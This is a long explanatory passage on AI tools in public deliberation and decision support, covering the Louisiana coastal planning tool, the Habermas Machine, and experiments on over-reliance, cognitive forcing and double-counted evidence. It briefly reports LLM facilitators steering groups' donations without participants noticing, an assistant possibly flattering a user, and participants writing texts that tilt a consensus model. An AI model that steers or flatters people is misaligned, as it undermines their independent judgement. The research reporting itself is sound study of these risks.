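Suppose experts score three invented plans from 0 to 100 on flood protection and on how much wetland they preserve. The council combines the two scores with a weight w for flood protection:

total = w × flood protection + (1 − w) × wetland

| Plan | Flood protection | Wetland | Total, equal weights | Total, 70% on flood protection | Total, 30% on flood protection |
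|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | **75** | 55 |
| B | 70 | 70 | **70** | 70 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 56.5 | **78.5** |

Each plan ranks first under a different set of weights, so residents can accept every score and still disagree about the plan. If the screen shows only "Recommended: plan B", they can't tell that B ranks first only when flood protection gets between about 45% and 60% of the weight. A resident who rejects B because she cares more about flooding isn't under-relying on the tool, since accuracy is only one measure of a good decision. Choosing the weights is a value judgement that the people who will live with the result should make, as Denver's policymakers did when they chose a bullet. A programmer who sets the weights at 50% because that seems neutral has made that judgement for the residents.

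A tool can still narrow the choice without weights. A plan is on the trade-off frontier if no other available plan is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A, B and C are all on it. A plan D that scored 60 on both aims would not be, because B scores higher on both. The parties could therefore drop D without agreeing on anything else.

Weighted totals can also hide a plan on the frontier. Suppose a plan E scores 78 for flood protection and 55 for wetland. No other plan beats it on both, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. If a council required at least 75 for flood protection and 50 for wetland, only E would qualify.

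One way to learn people's weights is to ask them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the parties to an experimental dispute first divide 100 points among the issues. They earn a bonus for achieving what they said mattered more to them, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. Residents in a real dispute get no such bonus, so someone who wants plan A may claim to care only about floods.

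Showing several plans can still influence which one people choose. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) describes a hypothetical official who is drawn to the first urban-development option that a system lists. A council could guard against this by varying the order.

### Louisiana's planning tool

Louisiana faced a choice of this kind along its whole coast, which was losing land to the sea. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority had to consider hundreds of possible projects, the competing interests of stakeholders, and great uncertainty about the future. The authority asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, for help with the analysis, according to RAND's *Taking a Comprehensive Planning Approach to Address Coastal Vulnerabilities*.

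The Planning Tool, which RAND built, is optimisation software, not a language model. It searches for the combination of projects that scores best within set limits. Users can't discuss a plan with it, but unlike a simple tool, it generates and compares options.

*Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration* (Groves, Sharon and Knopman, 2012) describes how the state's planning tool worked. Separate models first predicted what each project would do under two scenarios, one with moderate environmental conditions and one with worse ones. For each of several budgets between $20 billion and $100 billion over 50 years, the tool then looked for the group of projects that would most reduce expected flood damage and build the most land. People could not have done this search by hand, since even 30 projects can be combined in more than a billion ways.

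Every plan had to fit the available money and natural resources, and could not contain two projects that ruled each other out. The analysts could also force a project into or out of a plan, or require a particular outcome. If a fishing town wanted a marsh project that the tool had left out, for example, the analysts could force it in, run the search again and show how much flood protection the rest of the coast would lose under the same budget. The town and its neighbours could then debate whether the marsh was worth that loss.

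For each plan, the tool also calculated the damage that would remain after floods of different severity, and the effects on shrimp, oysters, alligators, fresh water and other natural benefits. It covered how flood risk would fall on different socioeconomic groups, and whether a plan would support shipping, the oil and gas industry and cultural heritage. These details matter to the people affected, because an average level of protection doesn't show whether a particular village gets none.

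But the search maximised only flood protection and land. A shrimper could learn how each plan would affect shrimp, but those effects influenced the choice of projects only if someone had made shrimp a constraint. Choosing those two aims was a value judgement, though a more visible one than a set of hidden weights.

In *Decision Support in a Changing and Contentious World* (2014), David Groves, the tool's developer, explains that the authority used it to propose alternatives and show stakeholders the main trade-offs between them, rather than to find a best strategy. The US National Research Council calls this approach "deliberation with analysis". The authority also collected public comments through an outreach programme. The state legislature unanimously passed the resulting 50-year, $50 billion plan in 2012.

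### What the tool changed

Groves and colleagues estimated that the plan would greatly reduce flood risk in both scenarios. Under the moderate one, the coast would stop losing land by 2040 and then start to gain it. Under the worse one, it would keep losing land, but much more slowly. These forecasts come from the models that informed the choice of projects, so they aren't independent evidence that the choice was good. The researchers also warned that projects might affect each other in ways that the tool did not capture.

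It is also hard to tell how much the tool contributed to the agreement. Groves reports that earlier efforts had largely failed, while this plan won broad support from groups that often opposed each other. But no comparison state faced the same problem without the tool, and the memory of two destructive hurricanes may have made people more willing to compromise. The unanimous vote also doesn't show that residents understood the trade-offs, or that their comments changed which projects the authority chose.

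*Planning Tool Methods and Results* (Wilson, Panis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the authority has secured over $20 billion for coastal projects since its 2007 plan. RAND developed the tool for the 2012 plan, so the tool can't account for all of that money. Officials kept the tool and had it revised for later plans, which is better evidence that they found it useful. *2023 Draft Coastal Master Plan* (Groves, Panis and Wilson, 2021) says the state updates its master plan every six years, which gives it a chance to correct forecasts that turn out wrong.

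### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Planning Tool works with quantities such as dollars of damage and square miles of land. Many public disputes are instead about opinions that people express in words. Google DeepMind built a system of language models for these disputes, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

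Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They put most participants in groups of about five and gave them questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
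3. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Every person's ranking counts equally, and the voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The software repeats the process to produce several winning drafts.
4. The participants see these drafts and rank them themselves. The group's top choice goes back to everyone, and each person privately writes a critique of it.
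5. The machine writes new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the best revision.

So the participants have the final vote, but the models' predictions determine which statements they can vote for.

### What participants preferred

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with a skilled mediator. Neither the machine nor the mediators could revise their statements after critiques.

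The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

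In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They may have done so because they had put more work into it by then, so the researchers ran a further experiment comparing revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher, so the feedback did improve the statements in the participants' judgment.

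Participants also moved somewhat closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20). The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In 60% of rounds, though, participants said their view had stayed the same, and in 30% they said it had moved towards the group's.

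A comparison group of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their views did not converge. This suggests that reading other people's opinions is not enough to bring views together, but reading and rating opinions is a weak substitute for a real discussion, in which people can ask questions and answer objections. Views also converged to a similar extent when the winning statement came from a human mediator. The benefit may therefore come from the procedure, in which case the language model's main advantage is writing a statement in seconds.

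Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements just reflected the majority's views. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. In an analysis of the texts' meaning, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the machine to discuss nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Many separate groups may move the same way because the arguments are good or because the model is slanted. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the way people's views moved, which makes a slant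 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Who sets the question and the goal

The participants had no say in what they discussed. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those that seemed unsafe, unclear or likely to provoke offensive comments. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that this puts the AI system in charge of the political agenda. He also suspects that a project like this works as marketing for Google, because people who see AI as good for democracy may demand less regulation of it.

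Generating the questions this way makes sense for an experiment that needs thousands of them, and a real assembly could supply its own. The objection matters more if a government adopts the whole system, including the generated questions, because a group asked to choose between plans A, B and C can't easily propose moving the houses away from the water. Google's motives don't change the results, but they are a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

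Another objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. The machine's designers reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that common ground can take several forms. For example, a statement could set out where a group agrees and where it still disagrees, which would give the next discussion an agenda.

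Such a statement would be useful, but the machine learned to write statements that people endorse, and the easiest ones to endorse may avoid the hard choice. Every resident in the flood example could sign "We want safe homes and healthy wetlands", but it wouldn't help them choose between A, B and C. The designers acknowledge in their essay that the method might produce short, bland statements in large groups.

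The same essay describes a case in which the people affected by a tool helped change it. In the early 2000s, Americans were arguing about how to allocate kidneys for transplant. The system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to urgency. Many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates led to a new formula that weighed ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula.

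These patients helped decide what the formula should count, which gave them more influence than the Habermas Machine's participants had. But the process took 20 years. The designers hope AI can speed up such consultations. Faster drafting would help, though some of those years may have gone into building the trust that made people accept the result.

### Taking part without talking

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, which protects them from social pressure and prevents anyone from dominating the discussion by talking the most. But they can't ask what someone meant or get to know the people they disagree with. The designers accept that a policy everyone supports in principle may later fail if the parties don't trust each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

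The lack of contact also makes it harder to catch the machine's mistakes. Each participant can check the group statement against their own opinion, as the students in the flight simulator could check the aid against the gauges. But participants don't see what the others wrote, so they can't tell whether the statement misrepresents the others' views. The second model may also predict some people's rankings badly, particularly if they write in non-standard English. The designers suggest showing participants the model's predictions about them so that they can correct any errors.

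Some people may not want to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey in which people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. The difference was largest among people sceptical of AI. The Habermas Machine's participants often said they liked the process, but this feedback leaves out people who would refuse to use it. If sceptics stayed away, an assembly would no longer represent the public, even if the machine treated the remaining members fairly.

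*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI has made the mediator faster, but that participants still have to read, write and come back, which limits how many will do it. However, Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person's initial answer to a language-model agent. In the closest comparisons, the groups of agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups had. A logic puzzle is very different from a dispute over wetlands, but a council shouldn't assume that simulated residents will agree and disagree as real ones do.

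### Steering and manipulation

An AI system can also assist a live discussion without replacing it. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* with 879 people in groups of three. The groups held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, every group had one discussion without a facilitator and two facilitated by a language model in different styles.

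The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Their most common reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Agreement may not have increased partly because groups already had a reason to compromise, since those that agreed more had more influence over the final donations, and partly because the facilitator had only five minutes to help.

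The facilitators also changed how much of the money went to some charities, by up to 5.5 percentage points, which Parisi and colleagues call steering. They found it in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so some of the shifts may be due to chance. A shift isn't necessarily bad, since a facilitator may bring up a good point that the group had missed. But the participants could not have noticed the steering, because people can see it only by comparing many groups. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result.

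Whoever runs such a system could steer people on purpose, and language models are already very persuasive in text conversations. The operator of the Habermas Machine could also do this less obviously, by changing the drafts that people can vote on. To detect this, an outside auditor would need to see the drafts that never reached the participants, because publishing the voting rule would not reveal it.

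Participants can also try to manipulate the outcome. The machine counts only rankings, not how strongly people claim to feel, so exaggeration is less useful, but it relies on people describing their views sincerely. Its designers say researchers still need to find out how much insincere answers could distort the result. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), participants can also write texts that tilt a consensus-writing model towards their side, but defences substantially reduce the problem.

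### Whether the decisions get better

Tessler and colleagues measured whether people liked the statements and whether their views moved closer together. No group had to make a decision that took effect, so the experiments can't show whether the machine leads to better decisions. Agreement alone is poor evidence that it does, since consensus did not track accuracy in Shao's simulations, where the puzzle had a right answer.

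The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If most residents wrongly believe that wetlands make flooding worse, it may write a clear, popular statement repeating this error. Its designers recommend using it within a larger process with a balanced group of participants, and note that citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts. The British assembly skipped that stage. The designers also don't know whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake.

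Researchers can test some of this even when no plan is correct for everyone. They could give some groups the machine and others a human facilitator, then check whether participants know what they would give up under each plan and whether those who didn't get their way still accept the decision a year later. They could also include a plan like D, which scores 60 for both flood protection and wetland, alongside B, which scores 70 for both. If those two scores cover everything the residents care about, a group that agrees on D has made a mistake, however its members weigh the two.

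## Interface designs tested against over-reliance

The Nairobi clinicians, Nottingham mammogram readers and Dane County commissioners had different jobs, tools and questions to answer, so comparing them can't show which part of a tool's design changed how people used it. Researchers who study interfaces usually keep the task and the AI the same and vary what the user sees or has to do. They have tested explanations, delays, selective advice and tools that withhold their own answer. Most of these experiments used short tasks and people recruited online, so they are better evidence of how a design works than of how much it would help in a hospital or a court.

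### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. The 370 results came in different units, such as accuracy and error, so the researchers converted them all to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how widely the scores vary:

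g = (average with AI − average in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people with an AI average 66.4, then g is 0.64.

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same average in real experiments when they compared people with AI to people alone (uncertainty range 0.53 to 0.74), so the AI usually helped its users. But when they compared people with AI to the better of people alone or AI alone, g was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On the invented test, that better performer would score 68.7. So the experiments show augmentation on average but no synergy.

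The second comparison is slightly unfair to the teams because it measures them against whichever did better in the experiment, the people or the AI, and luck partly decides which one that is. This can't explain the large difference between two groups of experiments, though. Combining people and AI produced synergy (g = 0.46) in experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone, but the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI did better.

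Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 cases in each task. In the bird task, people's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than the AI's, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 mistakes. In the hotel review task, they rejected correct recommendations four more times per 100 cases than they corrected mistakes.

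Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but people who score 55% on a question with two answers do barely better than guessing, so they may have had almost nothing to add to the AI's answer, however well they judged when to use it. Guo and colleagues found the same problem in another experiment with fake reviews.

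The average of −0.23 depends on which tasks researchers chose. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. In tasks where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, g was 0.19. There were only 34 such results, and the true average could be zero (−0.09 to 0.48), but it was significantly higher than the average for tasks with fixed answers. The sample ends in mid-2023, so it includes little work with current language models.

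### Explanations and outcome feedback

Many designers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, because users would notice bad reasons and reject the answer. An explanation might highlight the words in a review that influenced the AI, list the factors behind a risk score, or give reasons in sentences.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI synergy did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations. The same was true of displays of the AI's confidence. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on both and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

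One reason may be that users don't read the explanations. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites several studies in which most participants hardly engaged with them. Those who did engage could become overconfident, even when the explanation contained nothing useful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite the law school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. Guo and colleagues re-analysed that experiment and found that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which is a reason to be careful with Amin and colleagues' reading.

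Checking an explanation also takes effort, and is worthwhile only if it is easier than solving the problem unaided. If tax software shows each step of a calculation, the user can find the step that is wrong. But seeing which words led an AI to flag a hotel review as fake doesn't help a reader who doesn't know whether those words suggest a fake. To find out, the reader would need to see many reviews and learn afterwards which ones were fake.

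Berger, Burton and colleagues (August 2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this kind of learning in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. They report that only ten of these studies gave any participants outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case). The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice or feedback.

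Participants working with AI who saw explanations but got no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, range −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, g was 0.30, but the effect could be zero (range −0.18 to 0.48). The two groups differed by 0.60 (range 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

If feedback caused this pattern, explanations may work when people get a chance to learn which ones to believe. But the evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The positive estimate rests on 24 results from at most ten studies, which may have had something else in common, such as tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues checked this by adjusting for each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed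 the same. They could not adjust for unrecorded characteristics, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback also has to show whether the decision changed the outcome. The physicians who kept believing in a useless drug saw whether each patient recovered, but not what would have happened to that patient under the other choice.

Experience does not always make people more careful either. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data on individual questions, in which participants learned to follow a better-performing AI if they had useful signals of its quality. In the cockpit research, however, people who worked with a reliable aid gradually stopped checking it. In longer experiments, people could therefore use AI better or become more careless, depending on how often it fails and whether they notice.

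### Thinking before seeing the advice

Someone who sees an AI's answer straight away may spend their time looking for reasons to accept it. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think first. One version requires users to record their own answer before the AI's appears, and another makes them wait for the AI's answer.

The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared three forcing designs with more conventional explanations. According to Miller's summary, the forcing designs slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly because people rejected more of the AI's incorrect recommendations. But overall performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked the forcing designs least.

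The formula for team accuracy shows how a design can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. A forcing step may raise r0, the chance of a correct decision when the advice is wrong, but lower r1, the chance of a correct decision when the advice is right. It improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × rise in r0 > a × fall in r1

where a is the tool's accuracy. Suppose the step raises r0 by 10 percentage points. The table shows how small a fall in r1 would cancel the benefit.

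| Tool's accuracy | Fall in r1 that cancels a 10-point rise in r0 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7 points |
| 80% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 0.5 points |

With a very accurate tool, even a slight loss of useful reliance outweighs a large reduction in over-reliance. So an experiment that plants errors in half of the recommendations will make friction look much more valuable than it would be with a good tool in daily use. This doesn't apply when accepting a wrong recommendation is far worse than rejecting a right one. Shutting down a working engine is such a mistake, so a pilot should probably pause before doing what a warning system recommends, even if the system is nearly always right.

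Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) review the research on cognitive forcing in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* and warn that it can lead to under-reliance. In Everett's trial, the doctors who answered first did slightly worse, though that could be chance.

Using the same step for every case also doesn't show users which cases deserve more thought. The traffic-light ratings in Qazi's trial with physicians were meant to do that. Another option is to replace the delay with a question, which, unlike a delay, can direct attention to a particular weak point. Ma, Chen and colleagues mention a study by Danry and colleagues in which an AI phrased its explanations as questions to help people notice flawed statements.

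### The effort of correcting a tool

Friction can also increase over-reliance if it makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they found a mistake were less likely to revise the AI's labels than those who didn't.

Paying people for good performance did not improve their work. The researchers suspect that the participants were already trying hard. If so, carelessness doesn't fully explain why they accepted more labels. Even a conscientious person can let a doubtful label pass when changing it takes several extra clicks.

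The researchers recommend designing such tasks to take the same amount of work whatever the AI suggests. They also suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion, though they warn that this may not change the underlying behaviour.

Many tools in use make it easier to agree than to disagree, though nobody intended this. A doctor can sign a report that the software has already filled in, but has to rewrite it to disagree. The extra effort doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, though. The Allegheny hotline workers resisted faulty scores even when they had to ask a supervisor, perhaps because protecting a child is a better reason to make the effort than correcting a label.

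Equalising the effort isn't always the right choice either. If the tool is much better than its users, making disagreement easy will let them reject more good advice. For example, a hospital could ask doctors for a short reason when they override a warning about a dangerous drug combination, and accept that this also discourages some justified overrides.

### Giving advice only where it helps

A tool can also reduce the burden of checking by giving advice only when the user needs it. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes an experiment by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin in which people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Some had no algorithm, some had one that simply predicted which candidates were good, and others had a "complementary" one that made recommendations only where people were likely to be unsure or wrong. People with the complementary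 algorithm made the most accurate decisions.

This design saves people's attention for cases in which advice can change the decision. It also avoids overruling people where they already do well, as with the birds. But designers need to know in advance where people go wrong, so they have to collect decisions made without the tool and know the right answers. Those answers are hard to get in hiring, because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have done.

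The tool can also mislead users when it gives no advice. If they learn that it gives advice when they are likely to be wrong, they may take the lack of advice as approval. The students in the flight simulator and the mammogram readers in Nottingham both missed problems that their aids had left unmarked. To avoid this, users would have to understand that the tool gave no advice because people usually judge such cases well, and that it hadn't cleared this particular case.

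According to Harvard SEAS, the university's school of engineering, Harvard researchers tested an experimental model with more than 1,000 participants. The model adjusts its recommendations to each user. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the best results, and this helped people make more accurate decisions.

Designers decide what "best" means. A system designed only for immediate accuracy might give a trainee the answer every time, while one designed for learning would sometimes withhold it. The Harvard researchers are also concerned about learning, because people who rely on recommendations learn less about the subject over time.

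### Evidence instead of an answer

All of these designs still end with a recommendation from the AI, which Miller thinks is the main problem. He describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never chooses for you. Miller argues that most decision-support tools resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

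If a tool gives a feverish patient's diagnosis as pneumonia and lists reasons, the doctor has to work out how the tool reached that diagnosis and whether the reasons are sound, as well as diagnose the patient herself. With evaluative AI, she might instead enter pneumonia as a suspicion, see which findings support it and which don't, then enter a second possibility and compare the two. She has no recommendation to accept or reject, so all of her effort goes into explaining the patient's symptoms. Miller bases this approach on research showing that experts start with a few intuitive guesses and test them one by one, and that good experts look for evidence against their guesses as well as for them.

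Giving people evidence instead of a recommendation has several drawbacks. Where a formula predicts better than experts, a tool that withholds its answer leaves out its most useful output. A doctor who never thinks of the right disease will not get evidence about it, unless the tool also suggests possibilities, which Miller allows. People can also over-rely on the evidence if the tool invents a finding or leaves out the one that matters. Exploring options takes time, so Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes.

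Miller's paper makes a proposal but reports no experiment. When he asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, but people may not enjoy using what they say they want. Participants in Buçinca's experiment disliked the designs that made them think more.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. In the first, people classified texts with an AI that gave a recommendation, evidence for and against each answer, or arguments against the user's own answer. Each version had advantages and disadvantages. The second studied pilots, who found it harder to combine information from many sources than to interpret it. Showing them the constraints at nearby airports throughout the decision led to less over-reliance than recommending an airport, and the pilots accepted it better. Combining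 the two led to faster decisions.

Reicherts and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 21 people built an investment portfolio for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old client who wanted to invest for about ten years. They could choose from 31 funds and tried two assistants built on a language model. RecommendAI proposed funds. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote a plan with their reasons, and the assistant then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold.

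ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less effort. About half of the participants preferred each. The difference in portfolio quality is weak evidence, because the study had only 21 participants and one invented client. It is easier to believe that ExtendAI gave people fewer new ideas, since an assistant that starts from the user's plan will mostly improve that plan. Such an assistant could also flatter the user, as the one in Kenya may have done when it called the milk seller's choice great.

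Ma, Chen and colleagues tried to get around this by having the AI argue for its own assessment. In their experiment, people who had been admitted to a graduate programme predicted another applicant's chance of getting in. The participant and the AI each stated how much each aspect of the application, such as grades or research experience, counted for or against the applicant. They then discussed the points on which they differed, and either could revise their assessment. A prediction model supplied the AI's assessments, and a separate language model handled the conversation.

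People who used this system predicted more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately than people who got an ordinary recommendation with an explanation. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, on which both people and the AI were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Discussion can help most in such cases, and the researchers say it may be unnecessary when either the person or the AI is very good at the task. An AI that compromises could also give up a correct view because the user argues well.

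Other designs support single steps of a decision without presenting a complete answer. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied the treatment of sepsis, where doctors must balance fluids against drugs that raise blood pressure. They built eight kinds of cue, including ones that show what is unusual about the patient, what other doctors did in similar cases, and how risky the doctor's chosen plan would be. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while using them on difficult cases.

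Some cues helped doctors resolve contradictory findings, while others prompted them to consider an alternative or settle on a plan. The doctors valued cues that added to what they already knew, but many ordinary warning systems flag patients doctors are already worried about. The study describes how the doctors reasoned but does not show whether their patients would have done better.

These designs are hard to score by counting accepted and rejected recommendations. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that such counts miss much of what a tool does even when it does make recommendations. A doctor may follow part of a suggestion, or use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague. Even a wrong diagnosis may prompt a useful test. This is a fair criticism of experiments that allow only two responses. But a tool can influence a decision without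 improving it, and a wrong diagnosis can also prompt a painful test that the patient didn't need, so a broader measure still has to include what happened to the patient.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Another risk of discussing a case with an AI is that the user may treat its agreement as independent confirmation, even when the AI reached its conclusion from the same clue as the user and so added no evidence. Researchers call this correlation neglect.

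Suppose a doctor initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a fracture. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of a fracture by three, and the fact that the patient can walk divides them by four. The odds are now 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so she leans towards no fracture. An AI that is given only the X-ray detects the same shadow and reports a probable fracture. This gives her no new evidence. If she counts the shadow again anyway, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%, and she switches to leaning towards a fracture.

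In late November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced research on this problem. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, who compares the effect to an echo chamber. The underlying paper is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It models a person who answers a two-way question by adding up evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds. If the person ignores the overlap completely, the rule is

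total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Here β is the weight the person gives the AI, and 1 means taking its evidence at face value. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In this model, a weak AI can make the person less accurate than they would be alone, but only if

λ > 1 − β/2

If a person gives the AI's advice full weight, it can make their decisions worse only when they already have more than half of the AI's clues. Giving the advice less weight is safer, because the double-counted clues count for less, but the person also gains less from a good AI. The best weight therefore depends on the tool, and full trust is not always the right target.

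Any loss of accuracy is small in this model. With full weight and 90% overlap, the equations imply that the worst AI would reduce accuracy by about one percentage point, because double-counting changes the answer only in close cases like the fracture. Double-counting could make people overconfident in many more cases.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to 2,199 answers from an existing dataset. The answers came from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing the response of either GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with an AI.

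The participants under-relied on the AI, giving it only about a quarter of the weight that would have been optimal in the model (β = 0.285). They took some account of the overlap, though the data are not enough to determine how well. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At a quarter of full weight, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds 86%. So the dataset contains no example of the danger in Bennouna's comparison, and was unlikely to contain one.

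The researchers also simulated a user who handles disagreements with the AI better. Whenever the person and the AI gave different answers, the simulation used the one more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| People with the AI, simulated rule | 87.7% | 78.1% |

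With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, while people did so in 70%. The gap may not be under-reliance, because the rule used GPT-4o's record on every question and the people didn't have that information. Hullman and colleagues make a similar complaint about researchers blaming participants for lacking information. Even so, the people's caution lowered their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

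With Llama, people did better than the rule. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. If they are right, written explanations helped people catch the weaker model's mistakes, even though explanations made no difference in the average experiment.

Everyone in this analysis answered before seeing the AI's response, as in cognitive forcing. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would protect them from Llama's mistakes but also lead them to reject some of GPT-4o's correct answers. Kong and colleagues did not compare them with people who saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may have had no effect.

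Double-counting is probably a greater danger in radiology, because the doctor and the AI look at the same image. In an experiment, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement and did not allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. The Swedish MASAI trial partly divided the work in this way by letting the program decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

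## The European Union's rule on human oversight

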